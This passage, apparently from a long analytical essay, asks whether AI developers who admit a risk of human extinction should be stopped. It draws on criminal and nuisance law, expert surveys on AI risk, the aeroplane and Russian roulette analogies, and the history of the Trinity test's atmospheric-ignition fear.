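Criminal lawyers have dealt with people like the neighbour. Many American states base their criminal law on the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under the Code, a person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. Someone who should have noticed such a risk but didn't is negligent, which is a lesser fault.

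A developer who publicly gives a 10% chance of human extinction has shown awareness of the risk, and few juries would call that chance insubstantial. The argument would be over whether the risk was "unjustifiable". The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Code's reporter on a surgeon who performs an operation that will very likely kill the patient. The surgeon isn't reckless if he reasonably thinks the patient has no safer chance. Developers who say the world is safer with them at the frontier offer a similar defence, although the surgeon's patient can normally refuse the operation.

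Recklessness usually requires both a real danger and a guilty state of mind. In 1982 a man in Queens, New York, turned on a police car about 20 feet away, aimed a pistol at the windshield and pulled the trigger. A spent shell had jammed the gun. The state's highest court held in *People v. Davis* (1988) that this was not reckless endangerment, because a gun that couldn't fire created no grave risk of death. A dissenting judge thought another squeeze of the trigger might have killed someone. The majority answered that no evidence supported this and that the court had to judge the risk as it stood at the time.

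Simons added that the jam would have been no defence to a charge of attempt. An attempt means deliberately trying to commit a crime, and a faulty gun doesn't change what the person was trying to do. According to the commentary in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Part I. Criminal Attempt*, which follows the Code, someone who shoots a corpse or a tree stump, believing it to be a living person, is guilty of attempted murder, and so is someone who sets an explosive trap with a dud fuse. They are guilty because they have shown themselves to be dangerous, even though their acts posed no danger.

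The law of attempts lets prosecutors act against people who have done no harm and could have done none, but only if those people want the deaths or are practically certain of them. The Hawaii commentary explicitly excludes reckless driving from attempted manslaughter. Likewise, a neighbour who thinks his machine might kill everyone on the street, and hopes that it won't, isn't attempting to kill them. LaBossiere moves from a neighbour who insists that his project *can* kill everyone to one who is *trying* to, and the law of attempts covers only the second.

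| Neighbour's state of mind | Project is dangerous, nobody yet hurt | Project is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the deaths or is practically certain of them | Attempted murder | Attempted murder |
| Thinks deaths are possible and carries on | Reckless endangerment, if the risk is grave and unjustifiable | Neither crime, on the reasoning in *Davis* |
| Notices no danger | Neither crime; possibly negligent homicide if someone dies | Neither crime |

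A developer who sincerely believes the chance of catastrophe is 10% belongs in the middle row. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, neither crime covers what he did.

### Fear as a harm

LaBossiere also objects to the neighbour continuing to make his threat, which suggests another reason to stop him. Even an otherwise harmless project can harm everyone on the street by frightening them.

Fear is important to Nozick's explanation of why the law forbids assault, instead of allowing it whenever the attacker fully compensates the victim. Suppose you hear that someone may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does. Even if $2,000 would fully make up for the injury, you would spend the month afraid. Under a system of paid assaults, many people would live in fear but receive nothing because nobody attacked them. Nozick concludes that the public has a legitimate interest in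 prohibiting such acts, and that we must consider the effects of *permitting* an act as well as the effects of the act itself.

Nozick's reasoning supports stopping anyone who really does endanger the world. A rule that allows harms if the victims are compensated in effect forbids any harm that nobody could compensate, and extinction would leave no one to give or receive compensation. But the argument doesn't extend to harmless projects, because Nozick considers prohibiting only acts that cross the boundary of other people's rights, and merely making people anxious doesn't do that. Even without that restriction, the fear argument proves less than LaBossiere needs. If the harm comes from the announcement, the neighbour could end it by convincingly retracting the announcement, and then go on building.

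American courts have disagreed about whether groundless fear is enough to stop a neighbour. In *Everett v. Paschall* (1910), Justice Chadwick of the Washington Supreme Court considered a ten-patient tuberculosis sanitarium in a residential part of Seattle. The trial judge had found that infection was possible only within about three feet and that the people next door were in no danger. Their property had still lost between a third and a half of its value. Chadwick ordered an injunction, writing that the question was "not whether the fear is founded in science, but whether it exists", though he also mentioned careless nurses and germ-carrying flies. The injunction stopped a well-run sanitarium at a time when, according to the trial judge, tuberculosis caused one in seven American deaths.

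Michigan's Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Adkins v. Thomas Solvent Co* (1992). Twenty-two plaintiffs said publicity about polluted groundwater had lowered the value of their homes, although everyone agreed the pollution had never reached them and never would. Justice Boyle held that other people's unfounded fears did not significantly interfere with the plaintiffs' use of their land. The Washington Supreme Court took a position between these two in *Ferry v. City of Seattle*, a case about a reservoir planned near houses, where it asked whether there was a "reasonable expectation that disaster may happen".

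Even *Everett* doesn't support stopping people because of their own beliefs. The court acted on the neighbours' fear of the sanitarium, which the man who ran it did not share.

### Blame and forcible prevention

Nozick's account of punishment and self-defence shows why the mistaken neighbour is an awkward case. On the retributive theory he describes, the punishment a person deserves is r × H, where H is the harm and r, between 0 and 1, is the person's responsibility for it. A defender may use force up to f(H) + r × H, where f(H) grows with the harm and is at least as large as it. The first term applies to anyone, responsible or not, and the second adds the punishment that a guilty attacker deserves. A sleepwalker who carries a lit torch into a barn has an r of zero, so he deserves no punishment, but anyone may still knock the torch out of his hand.

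Unlike the sleepwalker, the mistaken neighbour may deserve a good deal of blame but poses no danger. Nozick doesn't say how his formulas apply to such a person. He leaves open whether H means the harm intended or the harm done, and in discussing self-defence he sets aside people whose intentions don't fit their real situation. Still, defensive force is meant to protect possible victims, so people who know there are none have no defensive reason to use it.

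The Model Penal Code's rules on force, as reproduced in Open Casebook's *Appendix*, have the same basis. People may use force to protect themselves or others when *they* believe it is immediately necessary. The other person's belief about his own machine doesn't settle the matter. Governments can step in earlier than a private defender, but they also need their own grounds for thinking there is something to prevent.

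The one good argument from blame to prevention comes from the law of attempts. Someone who shoots at a tree stump thinking it is a man may find a real man next time. A neighbour who would risk the whole street on a project he believes has a 10% chance of disaster has shown that he is willing to endanger others, and his next project may be dangerous even if this one is harmless. This is a reason to keep him away from dangerous work. Applied to AI, it might justify removing a company's leaders or refusing them a licence, even if their fears are exaggerated, but it doesn't justify halting the technology, because somebody with better judgement could take over the same work.

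### The radio, the denier and the price of candour

A rule that stops people because of their beliefs gives strange results. Suppose an inventor builds an ordinary radio, becomes convinced that it may end the world, and keeps working on it. Under the rule, the authorities must take it away from him but let his brother, who has built an identical radio and isn't worried about it, keep his. Now suppose a third inventor has built something that really could kill everyone and sincerely denies it. The rule lets him continue because he doesn't believe his invention is dangerous, which rewards him for never having looked into the question.

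The best repair is to require an informed belief, meaning one that independent experts share after examining the evidence. Some lawyers have adopted a similar requirement for criminal attempts that could not have succeeded. Under a New Jersey Courts jury instruction, the test is whether the defendant's conduct would have been a crime if the facts had been as "a reasonable person would have believed them to be". No reasonable person thinks that a radio can end the world, so the first inventor may keep his. The denier no longer escapes the rule, because the experts can contradict him.

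The repaired argument doesn't depend on what the developer believes. If informed outsiders think a project is too dangerous, they have grounds for stopping it whether or not the developer agrees, and the developer's admission is only further evidence. This is the evidence reading again, so it requires an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. For AI, the median expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%, well below Hubinger's figure for a single decade, so a halt would have to be justified at the lower number.

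Outside experts also depend on what developers tell them, and halting developers because they admit a risk would encourage them to keep quiet. Two amateur nuclear experimenters illustrate the incentive. Richard Handl, a 31-year-old Swede, kept a blog about building a reactor in his kitchen, including a small meltdown on the stove. The Local's *Swede held for building nuclear reactor in his kitchen* (2011) reports that the authorities noticed only when he wrote to ask whether it was legal. The radiation authority "answered by sending the police", according to TheJournal.ie's *Swedish man arrested over attempts to split atoms at home* (2011). Handl says that they found no dangerous radiation. Boing Boing's *Man busted for DIY fission experiments* (2011) quotes him as telling reporters, "From now on, I will stick to the theory". David Hahn was less open. As a 17-year-old in Michigan in 1994,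 he got advice from scientists by posing as a colleague and built his reactor in a backyard shed. Gizmodo Australia reports that it did produce dangerous levels of radiation and was discovered only by chance.

The loss of information could be large. In the earlier example, developers warned 60% of the time when the danger was real and 20% of the time when it was not. If fear of a halt cut those figures to 6% and 2%, there would be a tenth as many warnings, though each would be as informative as before. Silence would lower a 5% estimate only to 4.8%, instead of to about 2.6%. Companies might also stop asking their researchers for estimates, or stop hiring people who worry.

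Handl's case suggests a way to avoid this problem. He was charged with unauthorised possession of nuclear material, so the police didn't have to ask what he believed. A halt that depends on something inspectors can check, such as what a system can do or how much computing power went into it, gives developers less reason to hide their fears, especially if concealing evidence of danger carries a heavier penalty than reporting it. Employees are also harder to silence than companies, as Coxon and Hubinger showed. But a rule that halted a company's work because of one employee's statement would give the company a strong reason to control what its staff say.

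### "Someone else will build it"

Worried developers often say they continue because somebody else would build the same thing if they stopped. LaBossiere answers that this amounts to saying we must let one company risk killing us all because we must let somebody do it. He argues that humans could stop everybody, citing the agreements on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, though he admits that countries cheat a bit. Whether governments could do the same for AI is a question about competition between states, but we can judge one developer's use of this excuse without answering it.

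A developer who argues that his company adds nothing to the danger may be right, but he is still doing something he believes may kill everyone. Most people would not fully excuse a hired arsonist even if the client had a second one waiting. When every competitor uses this excuse, it also has the odd result that none of them is to blame for a danger they are all creating, since each can truthfully point to the others.

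If he means instead that the work is safer in his hands, his justification is like the surgeon's, and he would need evidence that his presence lowers the risk more than his contribution to the race raises it.

Neither version gives the neighbours a reason to leave him alone. If the man at number 9 says that the man at number 12 would build the bomb anyway, the neighbours must stop both men.

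## The aeroplane and Russian roulette analogies

LaBossiere describes the risk of an explosion from the neighbour's project only as "a decent chance". Two other common comparisons specify the odds: an aeroplane with a 10% chance of crashing, and a revolver with a bullet in one of its six chambers.

The historian Yuval Harari, with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, introduced the aeroplane analogy in a New York Times article in March 2023. Lohre's *Living with Artificial Intelligence, Great read about our future* reproduces the opening. As you board a plane, half the engineers who built it tell you there is a 10% chance it will crash and kill everyone on it. "Would you still board?" The three writers added that half of more than 700 researchers had given at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similar from AI, and that technology companies were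 racing "to put all of humanity on that plane".

In Axios's September 2026 update of the story, Boeing's head of safety tells you before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe.

### Who the engineers were

The "half" comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them replied. Most were not directly building the plane, since the survey included researchers whether or not they worked for a company developing advanced AI.

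AI Impacts asked all respondents how good or bad the long-run effect of human-level AI would be. It also asked some of them for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and others for the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The famous 50% figure comes from the question about control, which 162 people answered. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (Sundin, 2023) reports that exactly 81 of them said 10% or more.

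A year later AI Impacts repeated the survey with six publication venues instead of two and got 2,778 replies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) analyses these replies.

| Outcome | Year | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 50% |
| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 51% |
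| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 2022 | 149 | 5% | – |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The relevant response rate is 17%, not the 4% that Sundin objects to, which comes from dividing 162 answers by 4,271 people. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that respondents did not skip the extinction questions; AI Impacts assigned each version to a random subset to keep the survey short. With 162 answers, chance alone could shift the 50% by about eight points either way, but the larger 2023 sample gave nearly the same result.

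Sundin is right that people quote the question with the higher median. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, yet its median was twice as high in both years. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that this might be noise, or that people find a specific story more believable than the general statement that includes it. The much larger 2023 survey produced the same gap, which made noise a weaker explanation. A fairer summary is that the typical researcher says 5%, and that between 38% and 51% say at least 10%, depending on the wording. Some of that probability covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, and AI Impacts concedes that the share for literal extinction may be low.

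Critics also doubt that the respondents were typical. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation and suspects that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the answers. The invitations did not mention risk, and the median answer was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced AI, so the result did not come from enthusiasts for the subject. A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), did find that the experts least familiar with AI safety research were the least worried. Those who know the research may worry more because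 they are better informed, but the selection effect described earlier could produce the same pattern.

Most of these researchers did not want to stop. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 5% chose "much slower" and 30% "somewhat slower", while 38% wanted faster progress. In the aeroplane analogy, many of the engineers who feared a crash worked alongside people who wanted to take off sooner. Opinion may have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Unlike the 2023 question, this one included stopping, so comparing the two results doesn't show the size of any change.

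### Ten per cent and one in a billion

Aviation regulators require a risk of catastrophe far below 10%. Under American and European guidance for large airliners, each possible catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators based this limit on past accidents. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators therefore allowed one in ten million hours for all systems together, and divided that among an assumed hundred possible catastrophic failures.

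In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) roughly estimates how safe flying is. There are about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one accident per ten million flights. If each flight had a 10% chance of crashing, there would be 10,000 crashes a day.

Still, comparing 10% with one in a billion is misleading, because 10% covers the whole future of a technology and one in a billion covers one kind of failure for one hour. A fairer comparison uses the same period for both. Someone who lived aboard airliners for ten years, or 87,600 hours, would have about a 0.9% chance of a catastrophe if the systems just met the overall allowance. Hubinger's estimate for AI over ten years is above 10%, more than eleven times as high. The AI risk would also fall on everyone alive, and regulators permit less risk as the harm gets worse.

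Price wants the same principle applied to AI. He suggests one in ten million as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk to the species. But his slogan, "big bang, low bar", is mainly about when to take a risk seriously. He wrote the essay in response to an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of extinction as fearmongering. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction is well worth investigating, but justifying a ban requires a further argument.

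The comparison with aviation also assumes that people mean the small probabilities they give. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI fell by a factor of nearly a million after researchers gave them examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning. A drop of that size would turn 10% into roughly Price's one in ten million. AI Impacts doubts that this explains its own results, because a researcher who meant 0.0001% would probably have entered 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or slightly higher figures.

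The right limit on risk is above zero. If Harari and his co-authors had put the chance of a crash at "one in ten million" instead of "10 percent", nearly everyone would board. The aeroplane analogy is a good argument for halting a technology whose risk is too high but a poor one for halting it "whatever the probability", since every passenger accepts some chance of dying.

### Whether the passengers' choice is like ours

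The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023) called the analogy "wildly misleading" because engineers base flight safety on well-understood physics and data, while estimates of an AI apocalypse are "just made-up numbers". He is right about the difference, but a passenger would hardly be reassured to learn that the engineers could not calculate the risk and were only guessing. In the 2022 survey, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, and 9% put it at 50% or higher. Most people would not board a plane if its engineers disagreed that much. Half of the respondents said at least 10%, so the average would be at least 5% even if everyone else had said zero.

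A regulator would also refuse to let the plane carry passengers, because manufacturers must show that an aircraft is safe before it enters service. This rule governs only release, as does the proof of safety that Stuart Russell wants from AI developers. Manufacturers get their evidence from prototypes flown by test pilots, who have agreed to the risk. AI developers also test their systems before release, but if a system could escape human control during testing, the risk could not be limited to people who had agreed to it.

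Sundin objects that there is no plane. In 2023 nobody knew how to build AI much smarter than people, so asking researchers about its dangers was like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. Axios' version avoids most of this objection by making the dangerous aircraft the next generation. Axios also points to big advances over the past year in AI's autonomy and its ability to speed up AI research, so the dangerous design is less remote than when Sundin wrote. However, the updated story has a narrower conclusion. Passengers who heard Boeing's warning would want the company to stop work on the new aircraft but would have no reason to ground the existing ones.

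The aeroplane analogy understates the problem of consent. A passenger decides whether to risk his own life and can refuse to board, but most people have no such choice about the risks of advanced AI. A person with a fatal illness might sensibly accept a 10% chance of a crash to reach the only hospital with a cure, but that wouldn't entitle him to force everyone else in the airport onto the plane.

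The benefits are harder to compare. An ordinary flight gets you to a meeting or a beach, and the earlier break-even formula makes a 10% risk of death acceptable only if dying is less than nine times as bad as the trip is good. People would answer differently if the plane were the last one out of a besieged city where 30% of those left behind would die. Respondents to the 2022 survey gave, on average, a 24% chance of an "extremely good" long-run outcome from human-level AI and a 14% chance of an extremely bad one. Extinction is far worse than a flourishing future is good on most people's values, so the 24% chance isn't enough to justify a 14% risk of extinction. The holiday flight analogy leaves out that judgement.

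The story also gives the passenger a safe place to stay. A country that refuses to build advanced AI may be in danger anyway if another country goes ahead, so the real alternative to boarding is to ground every plane. Aviation regulators around the world did this for one model, Boeing's 737 MAX, in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. The United States let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had made changes. The moratorium was conditional and bound every airline, but regulators imposed it only after crashes that left other people alive to learn from them.

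### Icebergs and O-rings

Price also mentions a ship's captain who is warned of icebergs and doesn't slow down, and he discusses the space shuttle *Challenger* at length. The shuttle broke up after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because cold weather had made rubber seals in its booster rockets, called O-rings, fail. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had predicted such a catastrophe six months earlier. On the eve of the launch they argued for hours against going ahead, and Thiokol's managers at first agreed with them. NASA officials objected, one of them asking, "When do you want me to launch – next April?", and the managers then overruled the engineers.

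NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per shuttle flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA's engineers thought the real figure was about one in 100. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68, so the engineers were far closer than the managers.

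The *Challenger* disaster is a good reason to listen to technical staff when their managers are under pressure to launch, but it is a weaker precedent for halting AI. As Price says, Boisjoly and his colleagues had worked on the part that failed, and they could name the mechanism and the temperature at which they feared it. They also asked only for a delay until the weather was warmer, and the captain needed only to slow down. Delays that small can make sense at probabilities of disaster far too low to justify a long halt.

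### Drawing the line now

The aeroplane analogy involves a single flight, but people may face many technologies that each carry some chance of catastrophe. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses this to argue that we must refuse all such risks immediately. Anyone who accepts a chance of extinction in return for some benefit has no principled reason to refuse the next one, so the risks will add up until humanity is extinct. We must therefore draw a line at some point, and we must draw it now, because if we may put it off, we may do so forever. The writer compares our situation to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round. Raising the prize to a billion would make no difference, because the player would still die.

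If each round carries an independent risk p, the chance of surviving n rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ. With one bullet in a six-chamber revolver that is spun again before each round, the chance of surviving a hundred rounds is (5/6)¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 83 million.

| Risk each time | Survive 10 rounds | Survive 100 rounds | Survive 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 16% | 1 in 83 million | Practically zero |
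| 10% | 35% | 1 in 38,000 | Practically zero |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in a million | Over 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

If each round carries a 10% risk of extinction, even a few rounds add up to a large cumulative risk. If the risk is one in a million, it would take almost 700,000 rounds to reduce the chance of survival to a half. Any constant risk leads to extinction eventually, but if it is very small, that may take longer than the Sun will take to make Earth uninhabitable.

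The argument is weakest where it moves from accepting one risk to accepting them all. A society could instead set a limit now, above zero, on the total risk it will accept. If it were willing to accept a 1% chance of extinction over its next hundred dangerous projects, it could allow each of them a risk of about one in 10,000. The post is right, though, that we should judge a rule by what happens if people keep following it. By that test, "accept a 10% risk whenever the benefits look large" is a terrible rule, even if we have been lucky so far.

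The arithmetic also holds only if the rounds are independent, and much of the risk from AI may not be. If a gun has a 10% chance of being fully loaded and is otherwise empty, the first pull of the trigger is as dangerous as before, but someone who survives it will survive all the others. The chance of surviving a hundred rounds is then 90% instead of 1 in 38,000. Axios notes that a figure of 10% inside an AI company can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. If the uncertainty is about whether superintelligence is dangerous at all, building a second one may add little to the risk of the first. But we can't learn whether superintelligence is dangerous from having survived today's weaker systems.

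### Ruin and cost-benefit analysis

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, and four co-authors gave a more formal version of the argument in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) and used it against genetically modified crops. They would forbid any action with a suspected risk of ruin unless scientists are nearly certain it is safe. They define ruin as harm that spreads through a whole system and can't be undone, such as human extinction. They leave local harms, however bad, to ordinary risk management. They also treat ordinary natural variation as having practically no chance of ending life, since life has survived it for billions of years.

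They give two reasons for putting ruin outside cost-benefit analysis. One is that harm lasting forever is infinite, so even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite gain. But a halt may also carry a tiny chance of ruin, which raises the difficulty with infinite losses described earlier. The claim that the loss is infinite is also doubtful, because humanity would not have lasted forever, and a finite loss leaves the limit on p above zero.

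The other reason Taleb and his co-authors give is that people take risks repeatedly. A gambler who loses everything can't keep playing, so averages over many gamblers are a poor guide to his own future. If 600 people each play one round of Russian roulette for a million dollars, about 500 become millionaires and 100 die, but one person who plays 600 rounds is almost certain to die. Taleb and his co-authors conclude that if taking a small chance of ruin seems reasonable once, it will seem reasonable again, and that we should treat ruin as inevitable whenever there is a real risk of it.

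An ordinary expected-value calculation can account for this if it values the player's life highly enough. Suppose a player wins $1 million for each round he survives and values his life at $10 million. One round is worth 5/6 × 1 − 1/6 × 10, or about −$0.83 million, so he should refuse to play. If he played until he died, he would win $5 million on average and lose something worth twice as much. In both cases, he would break even if he valued his life at $5 million. Repetition doesn't turn a good bet into a bad one in this simple game, so anyone who is horrified by the hundredth round should have refused the first. With a risk of one in a million per round, the same calculation allows him to play, because he could expect to win almost a million times before dying.

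### Risks that shrink or come to an end

Even an endless series of risks need not make extinction certain, if the risks shrink fast enough. Suppose they are 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16, and so on. The chance of surviving them all is

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …

After one risk the chance of having survived is 3/4, after two it is 2/3, and after three it is 5/8. In general, after the risk of 1/N² it is (N + 1)/2N, which approaches 1/2 but never falls below it. Humanity could therefore face infinitely many extinction risks like these and still have an even chance of surviving them all.

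Repeated risks can make eventual extinction certain even if each is smaller than the last. With risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of survival after the risk of 1/N is only 1/N, which falls towards zero. The chance of survival stays above zero in the long run only if the risks add up to a finite total. The first series is therefore a counterexample to the claim that repeated risks must end in extinction, but someone would still have to show that real risks shrink that quickly. Flying became safer partly because engineers studied crashes. Nobody could study an extinction, so people would have to learn from near misses and smaller accidents.

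Success with AI might also end the series. A reader's comment on *On extinction risk over time and AI* argues that a developer who expects AI to make the world lasting and safe doesn't see it as one more round, because no rounds would follow. The post allows an exception for this case, if AI convincingly lowers the total risk of extinction by helping with dangers such as climate change and nuclear war. It allows another if the alternative is a fate worse than extinction, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

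Suppose that humanity would face a 1% chance of extinction every century without advanced AI, and that building it would carry a single 10% risk, like one round of Russian roulette, and then remove all danger. Building it would give humanity a 90% chance of long-term survival. If it were never built, the chance of survival would stay above 90% for the first ten centuries but fall below it from the eleventh onwards.

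But people could also wait. If fifty years of research cut the risk from AI to 2%, humanity would first face about a 0.5% chance of extinction from other causes and would then have a 98% chance of building AI safely. Its overall chance of success would be about 97.5%, compared with 90% if it built AI now. Safe AI would still end the series, only fifty years later. The reader who raised the objection thinks that the risk of literal extinction from anything other than AI is vanishingly small for the foreseeable future, so he too favours waiting. He supports working towards a global pause of many decades, as long as researchers use the time to learn how to make AI safe.

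## The Trinity test and the fear of igniting the atmosphere

In July 1942, one of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb asked whether it might set fire to the air. The physicists had no bomb to explode until July 1945, so they could investigate for three years without delaying the test.

People who cite the case today usually describe it as a gamble. Jason Matheny, then director of Georgetown University's research centre CSET, used it to argue for careful risk assessment before anyone applies AI to missile warning. He said that, by one account, the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of killing everyone as high as 10%, and that physicists did the calculations ruling it out only after the test. Fermi's figure is doubtful, and the claim about the calculations is wrong.

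### Teller's question

Edward Teller wanted to use the heat of a fission bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, to make light nuclei fuse in a tank of deuterium (heavy hydrogen). At a meeting in Berkeley, he asked whether that heat might also make the nitrogen in the air fuse. Those present included Emil Konopinski and Hans Bethe, an authority on the reactions that power the stars, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to take a train to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday there.

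Bethe meanwhile worked on the problem. In a 1991 interview, printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (2015), he recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that he had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. Teller was quickly convinced, and so was Oppenheimer when he got back. Teller later had Konopinski do a more thorough calculation at Los Alamos.

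### Why the air doesn't burn

Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so two of them fuse only if they collide at very high speed, which requires an enormous temperature. Fusion releases energy, which heats nearby nuclei. The reaction spreads only if it produces energy faster than the hot air loses it. The air loses most of this energy as radiation. The nuclei pass energy to electrons, which emit X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and the X-rays escape because air is largely transparent to them.

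After the war many scientists wrote to Bethe asking why stars can burn if air and water can't. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) answered that radiation escapes from the sun so slowly that the centre stays hot, whereas a bomb heats a small volume that cools almost at once. He put the temperature of the air around a bomb at about a million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even there, the main reactions take millions of years to use up their fuel.

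Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test, in a secret Los Alamos report known as LA-602. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they made a policy of exaggerating the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that nuclei fused practically every time they hit each other hard enough, and that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, the yield of the most dangerous reaction they thought likely. They then calculated a safety factor:

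safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" gives a safety factor, the ratio of the energy the heated air would lose to the energy the reaction would produce. If the factor is above 1, the reaction dies out. It was very large at lower temperatures but fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. The paper calls this decline the "only disquieting feature" of its results.

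No bomb could have come close to heating enough air to that temperature. The particles that carry most of the energy travel about 57 metres before they stop, so a bomb would have to heat a sphere of at least that radius all at once. If all the energy went into heating the air, this would take the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, and they thought that at most 1% of the energy would do so. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram, less than a hundred-millionth of the amount needed.

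Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still ended the report by saying that they could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning". They warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. They also thought a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb, because less of its energy would go into radiation. They recommended more work because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations".

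### How sure anyone was in 1945

Bethe said that at Trinity he was completely certain the atmosphere would not ignite, and worried only that the bomb might fail to go off. In a 1976 letter quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Time reported that he had earlier told a Senate committee, a little more cautiously, that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

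The historian Alex Wellerstein suspects Bethe was tired of the subject by 1991 and played down how much concern there had been. In a comment printed in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023), he says Bethe's colleagues could not dismiss the idea so easily at the time. Fermi took bets before the test on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, which Bethe remembered as a joke to relieve the tension. But Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, quoted in CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025), describes Fermi as worried about "undiscovered phenomena" at such extreme heat. James Conant, the president of Harvard, watched the test and at first thought the flash meant the atmosphere really had ignited, according to a quotation in The Irish Times.

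The people who had done the calculations seem to have been confident, but some who had only heard about them, including Compton, were not. Bethe said Compton never saw his calculations or Konopinski's better ones.

Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, point out that nobody in 1945 could call ignition strictly impossible without measured reaction rates. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure them, without telling the young physicists who used it why anyone wanted the data. The measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than assumed in LA-602. Teller also had another group redo the theory in 1951, with essentially the same result.

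In 1975, the radiation physicist Horace Dudley raised the fear again in the *Bulletin*. Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, had his staff simulate a 375-megaton explosion in air, with reaction rates set far above the measured ones. The reactions soon stopped, after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. In *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, Batzel (1975) called ignition of the air or sea "completely impossible".

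### Three chances in a million

The best-known number in the story comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who wrote about Compton for a Sunday newspaper supplement in 1959. By her account, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had proved greater than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

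There are good reasons to doubt Buck's story. Many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place. Bethe said she had completely misunderstood Compton, and that nobody had ever found a probability of that kind. LA-602 supports him on the probability, because its safety factor of 1.6 is a ratio between two rates, with no obvious way to convert it into three chances in a million. Compton may have named a limit, but it is hard to see what calculation could have produced a probability just below it.

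Buck also reports Compton saying that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Taken literally, this rules out any chance of ignition, however small, which is the possibility reading of the argument from acknowledged risk. His supposed threshold, by contrast, permits a small chance. The literal version has the usual problem with rules that ignore probability, which is that it also rules out the alternative. As a reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter pointed out, it was also conceivable that the atmosphere would ignite because the bomb was *not* detonated.

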